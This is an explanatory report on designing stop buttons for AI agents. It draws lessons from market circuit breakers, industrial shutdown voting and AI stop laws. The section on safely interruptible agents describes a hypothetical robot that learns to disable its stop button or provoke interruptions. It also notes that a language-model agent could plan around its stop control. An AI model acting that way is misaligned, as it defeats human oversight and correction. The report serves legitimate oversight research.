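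An automatic limit could have acted before anyone understood the problem. Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second and $100 million in about 41 seconds. A breaker set at $100 million, fifty times the account's official limit, would presumably have tripped rarely on ordinary days, but it would still have held the loss to roughly $7 million. When a failure is this fast, a generous limit can avoid most false stops and still give nearly as much protection. The same limit would not stop an agent that makes two wrong payments a day.

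Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Halts that spread on August 24, 2015

Three years later, on August 24, 2015, automatic halts themselves caused trouble. US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Asian markets, and the single-security limits triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. Those halts affected 327 products, an average of more than three each, while about 80% of such products had none.

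Part of the explanation is that other safeguards had delayed the opening of many shares. Nearly half of the securities the funds held hadn't started trading on the New York Stock Exchange when the market opened. Traders therefore had trouble valuing the funds, and the prices of many funds moved far from the value of their holdings. The delays in share trading had made the funds look faulty, and the limits then halted trading in funds as well.

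Missing prices can't explain all the wild swings, because a popular fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 had them too, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts in funds to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of traders willing to take the other side.

*Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that about 60% of the day's halts came while prices were rising from their lows. If those lows were mispriced, the halts interrupted the correction, so they were false stops even though the rule worked as written. Business Recorder likewise reported that the halts may have slowed the recovery. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), a trade body for fund companies, blamed the lack of a common procedure for reopening trading, which may have made prices more volatile.

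Groups of agents could run into the same problem. Suppose a shop pauses the agent that sets its prices. A second agent that orders stock may read the missing prices as zeros, place strange orders and trip its own circuit breaker. The shop can prevent this by having the paused agent's program send a "paused" signal and having the other agents wait when they receive it.

### The magnet effect

Traders can often see a market halt coming, and some may rush to sell before it starts. Their selling pushes the price towards the limit and makes the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, a circuit breaker can cause some of the false stops that people then blame on the market.

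Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the basic theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Traders who fear being shut out by a halt trade earlier, even at worse prices, which can increase both price swings and the chance of reaching the price limit that triggers the halt.

Suppose a shareholder needs cash today and plans to sell in the afternoon. A halt would cost this person $5,000, and selling immediately at a poor price would cost $500, so it makes sense to sell immediately if the chance of a halt is above 10%. Bad news then raises the chance from 5% to 12%. The shareholder sells, many others in the same position do too, and the falling price raises the chance to 30%. At that point it makes sense to sell immediately even for people who would lose $1,400 by doing so.

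*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a fuller model of a market whose traders all know about the breaker. Traders can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so those who have borrowed to buy shares want to reduce their risk beforehand. As the price nears the limit, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely than large rises. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that the breaker tends to lower the share price, and that its presence alone makes the price more likely to reach the limit. The final paper reports that market data support the model's predictions. It also finds that a breaker's overall effect on investors can be good or bad.

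#### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5% in either direction, trading halted for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index hit both limits on January 4 and January 7. The authorities suspended the breaker from January 8, after four trading days.

China's limits were unusually close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading until the next day. The first two US limits are six points apart, and the second brings only another 15-minute halt. Chinese traders therefore had a much stronger reason to sell as soon as the market reopened. Regulators have had little theory to guide them in setting thresholds, and MIT Sloan describes the process as largely trial and error.

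*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect new information. This is evidence against the circuit breaker, but it doesn't establish that traders were rushing to trade before a halt.

Studies that looked for such a race disagree. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found one, using the separate daily limits on individual Chinese shares. By one measure, the pull of a share's upper limit became six times as strong when the market index was within about 3% of tripping the breaker. But the sample was a small group of shares that hit their upper limits while the market was collapsing, and findings about their buyers may not apply well to frightened sellers. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found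 no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits, where the simple theory predicts a strong one.

Even the limits on individual shares, which have operated for much longer, have produced mixed results. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that they calm trading, but also cites a study of the Tehran stock exchange that found a magnet effect, to which large institutions contributed more than other investors.

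The magnet effect is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for what happened in January 2016. Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the breaker, so the effect can't have been the only cause.

#### Four halts in March 2020

The US breakers tripped four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The times and prices below come from the MWCB Working Group.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt (Eastern) | After trading resumed | Fall by the close |
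|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered somewhat, then fell | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. Halts exist to give people time to absorb news and find buyers, and the news was bad, so a lower close doesn't show that they were useless. The Working Group found that prices became steadier soon after each reopening and concluded that the halts had calmed the market "without causing harm". But the exchanges were reviewing their own safeguard, and prices might have steadied without the halts.

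*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group to address that problem. It found that immediately after trading reopened, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices both grew, but traders also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. The two findings are compatible if the first burst of volatility faded quickly.

WFE Research found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. However, WFE Research is part of the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body that shares the exchanges' interest in the answer.

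These halts are also a poor test of the theory. On March 16 the market reached the limit one second after the opening, before most large shares had completed their opening auctions, which left almost no time for a rush during normal hours. On March 9 and 12 it took less than six minutes. Futures on the index had already hit their own limits overnight on all three dates. March 18 was the only day the market fell towards the limit gradually, over about two hours, and one case is not enough to settle the question.

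International comparisons are also inconclusive. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses in that year's crash, but those countries differed from others in many other ways.

A designer can allow for the magnet effect without knowing how strong it is by leaving a wide gap between a short halt and a long one. The gap has little downside, and it gives people less reason to rush after the short halt ends.

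### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A market-wide halt stops everyone's trading at about the same time, so nobody falls behind a rival. A paused agent usually stops alone, so if it was bidding in an online auction, another bidder may win before it resumes. A 15-minute false stop may therefore do much more harm than the loss of 15 minutes of work, and a competitor has a reason to cause one, perhaps by forging a stop signal.

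Even in March 2020, trading didn't halt everywhere at once. CME, the exchange for index futures, took about a minute each time to halt its contracts by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays, and CME let the trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the official record after the halts. Firms that share nothing but an agent will probably need longer than a minute to coordinate a pause, since the exchanges already had a call open and had agreed on the rules.

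The organisations that distribute US market data test the market-wide circuit breakers four times a year, a practice that agent operators could copy directly. A rehearsal is a false stop that everyone involved knows is a drill, and people schedule it for a time when the interruption does little harm. Experience seems to help. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt of March 2020, and the Working Group suggested that practice from the first three was one reason. The fourth halt also came at midday, after a gradual fall, which would have made reopening easier.

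People who use agents might also produce a magnet effect. Suppose a company pauses all its agents for the rest of the month once they have spent $10,000. At $9,000, employees may hurry to start work that they would otherwise have left for later or dropped. The agents would then reach the limit sooner, after spending some of the money on less valuable work. A separate limit for each employee would remove this reason to hurry, because colleagues couldn't use up each other's share.

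### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent might also come to anticipate a pause. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which Perez cites, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how this could happen in reinforcement learning agents. These agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

A hypothetical robot earns 2 points for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 3 points for fetching one from outside. Its supervisor wants the boxes fetched but doesn't want the robot to get wet, so the supervisor halts the robot and carries it back in whenever it rains. If it rains on half of the trips and an interrupted trip earns nothing, going outside earns only 1.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days. It may also learn to disable the stop button, if it can, since every trip would then earn 3 points. If interruptions raised its reward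 instead, it would learn to provoke them.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in how the agent chooses its actions. If a person makes a robot go back inside, for example, the method treats this as if the robot had decided to go in itself. Whether this works depends on how the agent updates its estimates.

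Let *Q* be the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation, *r* the reward it has just received, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two standard learning methods adjust *Q* towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ × (the highest *Q* among all actions available next).
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ × (the *Q* of the action the agent actually takes next).

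Sarsa learns from the action the robot actually takes, so when the supervisor sends the robot back, the low value of that forced return reduces Sarsa's estimate of going outside. The robot gradually learns to avoid trips. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, which is still to fetch the box, so its estimate stays at about 3 points. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action often enough, so interruptions must leave it enough uninterrupted work to learn from. They also extended the result to an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment without randomness.

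The result offers a remedy that no regulator has for human traders, because a designer can change how a halt affects an agent's learning. But the result covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. An agent built on a language model could read about its stop control in a manual and plan around it without ever having been paused.

Safe interruptibility keeps a false stop from teaching the agent bad habits, but it also prevents the agent from learning from a justified stop. The robot never learns that its supervisor doesn't want it out in the rain. Unless somebody also changes its rewards, it will try to go out the next time it rains, and the supervisor will have to stop it again.

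## Who may press the button, and how many must agree

How often people pause an AI agent by mistake depends on how many people can pause it and how careful each of them is. Anyone can stop an escalator, but chemical plants reserve the emergency shutdown for trained operators. A company that runs AI agents can let anyone pause them, limit this to trained operators, or require two people to agree.

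### The case for giving everyone the button

Nobody knows in advance who will see the danger. Perez imagines an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child would almost certainly not be on a list of authorised users, but anyone could press a red button on the oven.

There may also be no time to find somebody on the list. If a faulty agent does $1,000 of damage a minute, a witness who takes five minutes to reach an authorised colleague allows another $5,000 of damage. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules dealt with this problem by requiring drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry explosive charges on duty. A driver who ran over one had to stop, whoever had put it on the track.

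The argument also holds only if a mistaken stop does little harm. That is roughly true for an empty escalator but not for a chemical reactor. For an AI agent, the harm depends on the task. Anyone in the office can safely halt an agent that is drafting replies, but halting one halfway through a payroll run may leave some staff unpaid.

Finally, an open button protects people only if they use it, and about a dozen people walked past the one at Davis station without pressing it. An open button is therefore less useful than you'd expect from the number of people near it. That isn't a reason to restrict who may press it, because people who never press it don't cause false stops either.

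### What each extra holder adds

The argument against letting anyone press the button is that mistaken presses add up. Suppose one press halts the agent, and each person with access to the button independently halts 1% of harmless runs by mistake and catches 60% of harmful ones. Two people would catch 84% of harmful runs and three would catch 94%. The gains shrink quickly because each new person helps only with harmful runs that everyone else missed. The share of harmless runs halted rises almost in proportion to the number of people at first, from 1% with one person to about 2% with two and 3% with three. With 100 people, it would reach 63%.

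The best number of holders therefore depends on what a pause costs. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 of the 100,000 runs is harmful, and a timely pause averts $10,000 of damage in each harmful run. If each pause costs $50, a third holder adds about $95,500 of benefit and $49,000 in false stops. A fourth would add only $38,000 of benefit for almost the same cost, so three holders are best. If each pause costs $400, even a second holder isn't worth adding.

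These figures are based on interchangeable holders, so they understate the case for having more of them. Warehouse staff may be the only people who can see that a purchasing agent has ordered the wrong goods, so giving the button to one of them helps far more than giving it to a fourth person in the accounts office. A company that limits the number of holders should choose people who see different things.

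The number of people who must agree can also depend on the size of the halt. ai-era.pages.dev's *Distributed Kill Switch*, a set of anonymous notes on a talk by the research firm Gartner, recommends letting any team member halt a single action or run, but only a small council halt a whole project. This makes sense because wider halts interrupt more work. The notes also describe Luyan Industries, a Chinese maker of car electronics, where any employee can reportedly stop a project or an agent. The speaker credited the policy with large business improvements, but nobody has corroborated them.

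### The unilateralist's curse

Letting more people press the button causes a problem even when all of them are well-meaning and equally careful. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for the group, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because only one person has to overrate it.

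Suppose a run is harmless, so pausing it would lose $300. Five people independently estimate what a pause would gain, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true figure with a standard deviation of $300. Each person presses the button if their own estimate is above zero. One person alone would press it 16% of the time, but at least one of the five would press it 58% of the time.

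*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, when any of five people can press the button, the one who presses it has the highest estimate of the danger, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. Each holder could apply it by demanding stronger evidence. If each of the five presses only when they estimate that pausing would gain more than about $250, the chance that somebody halts the harmless run falls back to 16%. The higher threshold does little harm when a pause is justified. If pausing would gain $300, one person with no extra caution would press 84% of the time, but at least one of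 the five cautious holders would press 98% of the time, so five holders who allow for one another can do better than one.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will act more conservatively, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. That is reasonable for a committee with time to deliberate, but someone watching an agent delete files can't work out how cautious to be from the number of colleagues who have the same button, and may not know that number. A designer would have to build the caution into the operators' training or the voting rule.

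Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has often turned out well, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede the historical record doesn't clearly favour their principle. The objection seems stronger for pauses than for most unilateral acts, because a mistaken pause is usually temporary. The harm is limited to the interrupted work and any cleanup, whereas one person who halts a harmful run that everyone else has misjudged may prevent a much larger loss.

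### One approval or several

Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining the judgements of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one decision-maker can approve it.

If the "project" is a pause, a button that either of two people can press is a polyarchy, and one that both must press is a hierarchy. With the same error rates as before, the polyarchy catches 84% of harmful runs and halts 2% of harmless ones, while the hierarchy catches 36% and halts 0.01%. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, the polyarchy is better when a pause costs less than about $237.

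An earlier version, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), concluded that the conditions favouring polyarchies seem more plausible. That conclusion concerned economic projects, and good projects may be fairly common. Harmful runs are probably rare, which makes a second approval for a pause more valuable.

There are also intermediate arrangements. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees, in which some set number of members must agree, and worked out how much consensus is best. The equivalent for a stop button is a k-of-n rule, under which any *k* of *n* authorised people must press. If each holder presses with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly *j* of them press is

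C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The chance of a halt is the sum of this from *j* = *k* up to *n*. Setting *p* to 1% gives the rate of false stops, and setting it to 60% gives the share of faults caught. The last two columns of the table are for holders who share some of their errors.

| Presses needed | False stops, independent holders | Faults caught, independent holders | False stops, shared errors | Faults caught, shared errors |
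|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 99% | 3.0% | 80% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 91% | 0.5% | 79% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 68% | 0.5% | 72% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost none | 8% | 0.5% | 19% |

If the five button holders act independently, requiring two presses instead of one removes 98% of the false stops and lowers detection by less than 8 percentage points. Over 100,000 runs at $50 a pause, two-of-five leaves the company about $903,000 better off than having no button, compared with $740,000 for one-of-five. At $400 a pause, two-of-five still gains $837,000, while one-of-five loses about $1 million. One-of-five is better only if a pause costs less than about $16. That threshold rises when harm is more common, reaching about $159 if 1 run in 100 is harmful.

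#### When holders make the same mistake

Real colleagues read the same screens and have had the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each person still presses by mistake on 1% of harmless runs, but half of those mistakes come from runs that alarm all five people, such as an agent deleting thousands of duplicate files. Suppose too that one fault in five is invisible to everyone and each person catches 75% of the rest, so each still detects 60% of all faults.

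Requiring two of five people to agree now produces five times as many false stops as before, because a second signature can't filter out an error that both people make. Requiring a third signature hardly reduces false stops further. The invisible faults cap detection at 80%, however many people hold the button. Two-of-five still produces fewer false stops than one-of-five. It also now misses almost nothing that one-of-five would catch, so it looks even more attractive than before in that respect.

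A second opinion can fail to help when both people share the same explanation. At DuPont's La Porte plant, the operators all blamed the alarms on a familiar problem. Requiring two of them to agree would have made a shutdown less likely, and adding more operators who believed the same thing wouldn't have helped much.

A second person can also agree with the first without checking. If the second person always agrees, requiring two of five people gives the same 4.9% rate of false stops as requiring one, and only adds a delay.

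#### Waiting for the second person

Sah and Stiglitz treated the working hours that committees take up as one of their disadvantages. For a stop button, the harm that continues while the first person looks for a second person matters more.

If the $10,000 of harm builds up evenly over ten minutes and the second press comes two minutes after the first, each justified stop averts $2,000 less. At $50 a pause, two-of-five then gains about $721,000 over the 100,000 runs, slightly less than one-of-five. The two rules would gain the same amount with a wait of about 1 minute 47 seconds. At $400 a pause, two-of-five remains far ahead despite the delay because false stops are so expensive.

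Two minutes may be optimistic. If three of the five people notice a fault, each at a random moment during the ten minutes, the first notices after 2.5 minutes on average and the second after 5, a gap of 2.5 minutes. An alert from the first person would shorten the gap if someone else were free to read it.

A company can avoid most of the delay if the first press holds the agent briefly while a second person checks, as in the stricter version of Toyota's andon cord. If nobody confirms within, say, two minutes, the agent carries on. Suppose each hold costs $5, a tenth of the cost of a full pause. The unconfirmed holds then cost about $24,000 over the 100,000 runs, and the company comes out about $879,000 ahead, more than with one-of-five or two-of-five with a two-minute wait. This works only if somebody reliably answers within two minutes. Otherwise the agent resumes harmful runs that one alert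 person had already caught, so a company with one person on the night shift should let that person's press stand.

### Voting among sensors

Engineers at chemical plants face the same choice with the sensors that trigger an automatic shutdown. In 1-out-of-2 voting, they install two sensors, and either one can shut the plant down. In 2-out-of-3 voting, they install three, and two must agree. Suppose each sensor misses 2% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal periods.

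| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | 2% |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 2-out-of-2 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Adding a second sensor reduces either missed emergencies or false shutdowns, and roughly doubles the other. Adding a third and using majority voting reduces both. It also lets engineers test or replace one sensor while the other two keep working. Where false shutdowns do little harm, a 1-out-of-2 system, in which either sensor can trigger a shutdown, is still the safer choice because it misses a third as many emergencies as majority voting with three sensors.

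Majority voting works much less well when the holders miss many harmful runs. Three holders who each catch 60% of harmful runs would catch only 65% under a two-of-three rule, compared with 84% for two holders who can each act alone. The majority rule reduces false stops from 2% to 0.03%, but a company whose staff miss 40% of harmful runs would gain more from better alerts than from a voting rule.

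Sensors can also fail together, as when the same residue clogs three identical gauges on one pipe. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that disables all three, 2-out-of-3 voting misses about 0.3% of emergencies instead of 0.12%. Engineers therefore use different types of sensor and place them at different points. For agents, a company could pair someone who watches the commands with someone who watches their effects, such as customers' replies or the bank balance.

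### Separate powers to recommend, order and restart

California's refinery rule divides the power to stop according to what people know. Any employee can recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit can order one. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations also lets every employee refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury, and it gives contractors' employees the same rights to refuse and recommend. A California Legislature analysis of SB 966, a bill from the 2025–26 session, lists the same three powers and an April 1, 2027 deadline for employers to write the procedures.

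If anyone can recommend a pause and an operator decides whether to carry it out, a pipefitter who sees a leak can start the process without knowing how to shut a refinery down safely. In the five-person example, suppose any one of the five can recommend a pause, and the operator accepts 90% of justified recommendations and 10% of mistaken ones. This catches 89% of harmful runs and halts 0.5% of harmless ones. Both rates are slightly worse than when two of the five must agree, but only one person has to notice the problem.

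The outcome then depends on the operator. If the operator is unreachable a fifth of the time, detection falls to 71%. The stop-work clause sets no deadline for an answer, although a separate clause gives the employer 30 days to respond to a written hazard report. The employer must, however, document every recommendation as well as every shutdown, so there is a record when an operator ignores a warning. This partly corrects the usual imbalance, in which only the person who stops the work is blamed.

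FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* describes the US rules for stopping offshore oil and gas work. The operator's procedures must give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly way. Only the person with ultimate authority on the facility can decide that the danger has passed and work can resume. That decision must be documented in writing as soon as practicable.

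It makes sense to require more agreement to restart a system than to stop it, because a halted system gives people time to think. This rule also helps with the unilateralist's curse, which is a stronger argument against letting anyone restart a system alone than against letting anyone stop one. Suppose five people can each restart a paused agent, and each would wrongly clear 10% of harmful runs, independently of the others. At least one of them would then restart 41% of the harmful runs. If two of the five had to agree, the figure would fall to 8%.

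A company could therefore let one person stop an agent and require two to restart it. In the earlier example of staff worn down by false alarms, a single reviewer restarted half of the harmful runs without a proper check, allowing $475,000 of harm. If a second reviewer independently approved half of those restarts by mistake, the harm would fall to about $238,000. At $10 for each of the 5,090 pauses, the second review would cost about $51,000. But it would save much less if two tired people approved each other's decisions. A busy team may also start to avoid pausing if it takes an hour to assemble the people who can restart the agent.

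Requiring signatures from two of the five holders instead of one also prevents a dishonest holder from halting everything without an accomplice. Either rule works only if the system can verify who is pressing the button.

### Who may stop an AI system today

Perez's survey of forty laws, standards and company policies found only seven with a binding requirement about stopping, all of them laws or government regulations.

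| Law | Who can order or carry out a halt | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing a high-risk system, or the organisation using it | The overseer judges it necessary, or the organisation has reason to see a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
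| Vietnam, Law on AI | The developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider or a regulator | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider or a regulator | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct problems |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a customer's licence | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

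Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or somebody's right to use it, which may leave the same system running for other customers.

#### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its own use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

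Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, both duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Perez's count of seven includes rules that are not yet in force, so it overstates how many stop duties are binding in December 2026.

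Even then, the duties will cover only high-risk systems. An agent that tidies a personal inbox, like Summer Yue's, would probably fall outside them.

Under the EU AI Act, the overseer whom the deployer appoints can press the button, but no public authority can. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a product with a lasting defect but are far too slow to stop an agent that is emptying an account.

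Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for acting on a system's output. With some exceptions, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a street camera, until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. One person can therefore stop such a system, but two must approve its results, which is similar to letting one person pause a system and requiring two to restart it.

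#### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. In effect, no other agency has to agree. This avoids having to find the right ministry, but Perez doubts that the arrangement could work in a real emergency, because no agency has the staff or procedures to handle one. Each agency may also assume that another will act.

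The minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company that never built one could receive a valid request and be unable to obey it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fill that gap. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and a state agency can also require a suspension. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. Unlike deployers in the EU, they have no explicit duty to stop using the system, although they may be the first to notice the problem. During a transition period, the state can also halt older systems that it judges to pose a risk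 of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

More legal authority would help in only some cases. In Perez's incident data, a stop was possible but missing in 632 cases, and legal authority was the missing element in 506 of them. That share depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For systems that act with little supervision, and for physical harm, the missing element was usually a technical means of stopping.

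#### Company policies

The companies that build the most advanced models have policies on when to stop developing or releasing them. Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's policy allows release only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's policy, the company halts further development when a model reaches "Critical" capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez found nothing in any of the three policies about halting a model that is already running for customers. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closer. Developers are expected to make sure that overseers understand when and how to interrupt a system, but the standard doesn't require developers to build the means of interrupting it.

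The company also decides whether its own threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had rolled back some training of one model in February and frozen some training environments in April. Companies do sometimes stop, but outsiders may learn of it only months later and can't tell how often a company considered stopping and went ahead.

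A full halt may need several companies to act. If an agent's developer, its deployer and a cloud operator must each cut off its part, and each independently has a 90% chance of acting in time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. This three-of-three rule results from who owns the servers, not from a deliberate choice. The antivirus firms, internet registries and other groups that fought the Conficker computer worm after 2008 had the same problem. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". No law in Perez's survey requires the companies behind an agent to cooperate in stopping it.

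#### Bills in the United States

No US law on AI gives an official the power to halt a running AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary could order them to use it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement, so one person would make the decision.

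Under the bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect while the Secretary took up to five days to decide. A federal appeals court could then review the order. Perez points out two weaknesses in the bill. The Secretary could act only after a defined incident had occurred, and the bill sets neither a time limit on the order nor conditions for restarting. The bill went to a House subcommittee and has not become law.

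Two California bills on stopping AI systems failed to become law. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. The PAUSE Act would have made a companion chatbot stop a conversation automatically after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. A human moderator, employed by the chatbot's operator or acting as its agent, would then have decided what to do, and only a person could have restarted the conversation.

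#### Outsiders

All of these rules give the decision either to a public official or to someone with a formal connection to the system. Hugging Face had no such connection to the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, and it didn't know whose they were. It could stop the intrusion because it controlled the servers under attack and had a security team that noticed. A smaller company without such a team would have needed outside help, and none of the seven laws gives an affected outsider the power to halt an agent. The company could complain to a national authority under the EU AI Act, but the authority would only have to take the complaint into account.

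## Checking identity without losing time

An identity check requires the person pressing a stop button to prove who they are, for example with a password, a badge or a digital signature, before the stop takes effect. It blocks forged stops, which come from people who have no right to press the button or who pose as somebody else. It also delays everyone with a good reason to press the button and blocks some of them, such as an employee who has left a badge at home or a passer-by who never had one.

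### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a fault loses $10,000 a minute until stopped, and a false stop costs $2,000. A 20-second identity check blocks 90% of spurious presses of the stop button, meaning those made when nothing is wrong. The check saves an average of $1,800 per spurious press but adds $3,333 of damage to each genuine one, because the fault runs for another third of a minute. It therefore saves money overall only if there are more than about 1.85 spurious presses for every genuine one, which is about 65% of all presses.

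More generally, let *r* be the loss per minute, *t* the length of the check in minutes, *b* the share of spurious presses it blocks and *F* the cost of a false stop. The check pays when the spurious share exceeds

*rt* / (*rt* + *bF*)

| Loss per minute | Damage added by a 20-second check | Spurious share above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $33 | 2% |
| $1,000 | $333 | 16% |
| $10,000 | $3,333 | 65% |
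| $100,000 | $33,333 | 95% |

At Knight Capital's $10 million a minute, the threshold would be above 99.9%. A password is reasonable for an agent that makes small, slow mistakes, but very hard to justify for one that can empty an account. Shortening the check lowers the threshold as much as slowing the losses by the same factor, so a two-second badge tap at $10,000 a minute has the same 16% threshold as a 20-second login at $1,000 a minute.

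The formula leaves out the delay when the check wrongly refuses a genuine person. If the check refuses 5% of genuine people, and each then needs another five minutes to find somebody with access, the average genuine press costs another $2,500, which raises the threshold from 65% to 76%.

The value of an identity check also depends on who makes the spurious presses. Identity checks don't catch honest mistakes by authorised people, or the misuse of valid credentials. The observer in the earlier example was right 95% of the time, yet 53 of every 54 stops were false. That observer was an authorised employee, who would log in correctly and halt the same harmless runs 20 seconds later. If the check could block only a tenth of spurious presses, the threshold would be 94%.

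A designer who relies on past records may also underestimate what share of stop signals will be spurious, because a stop signal without an identity check can go for years with little misuse until somebody decides to exploit it.

### Poland's open stop signal

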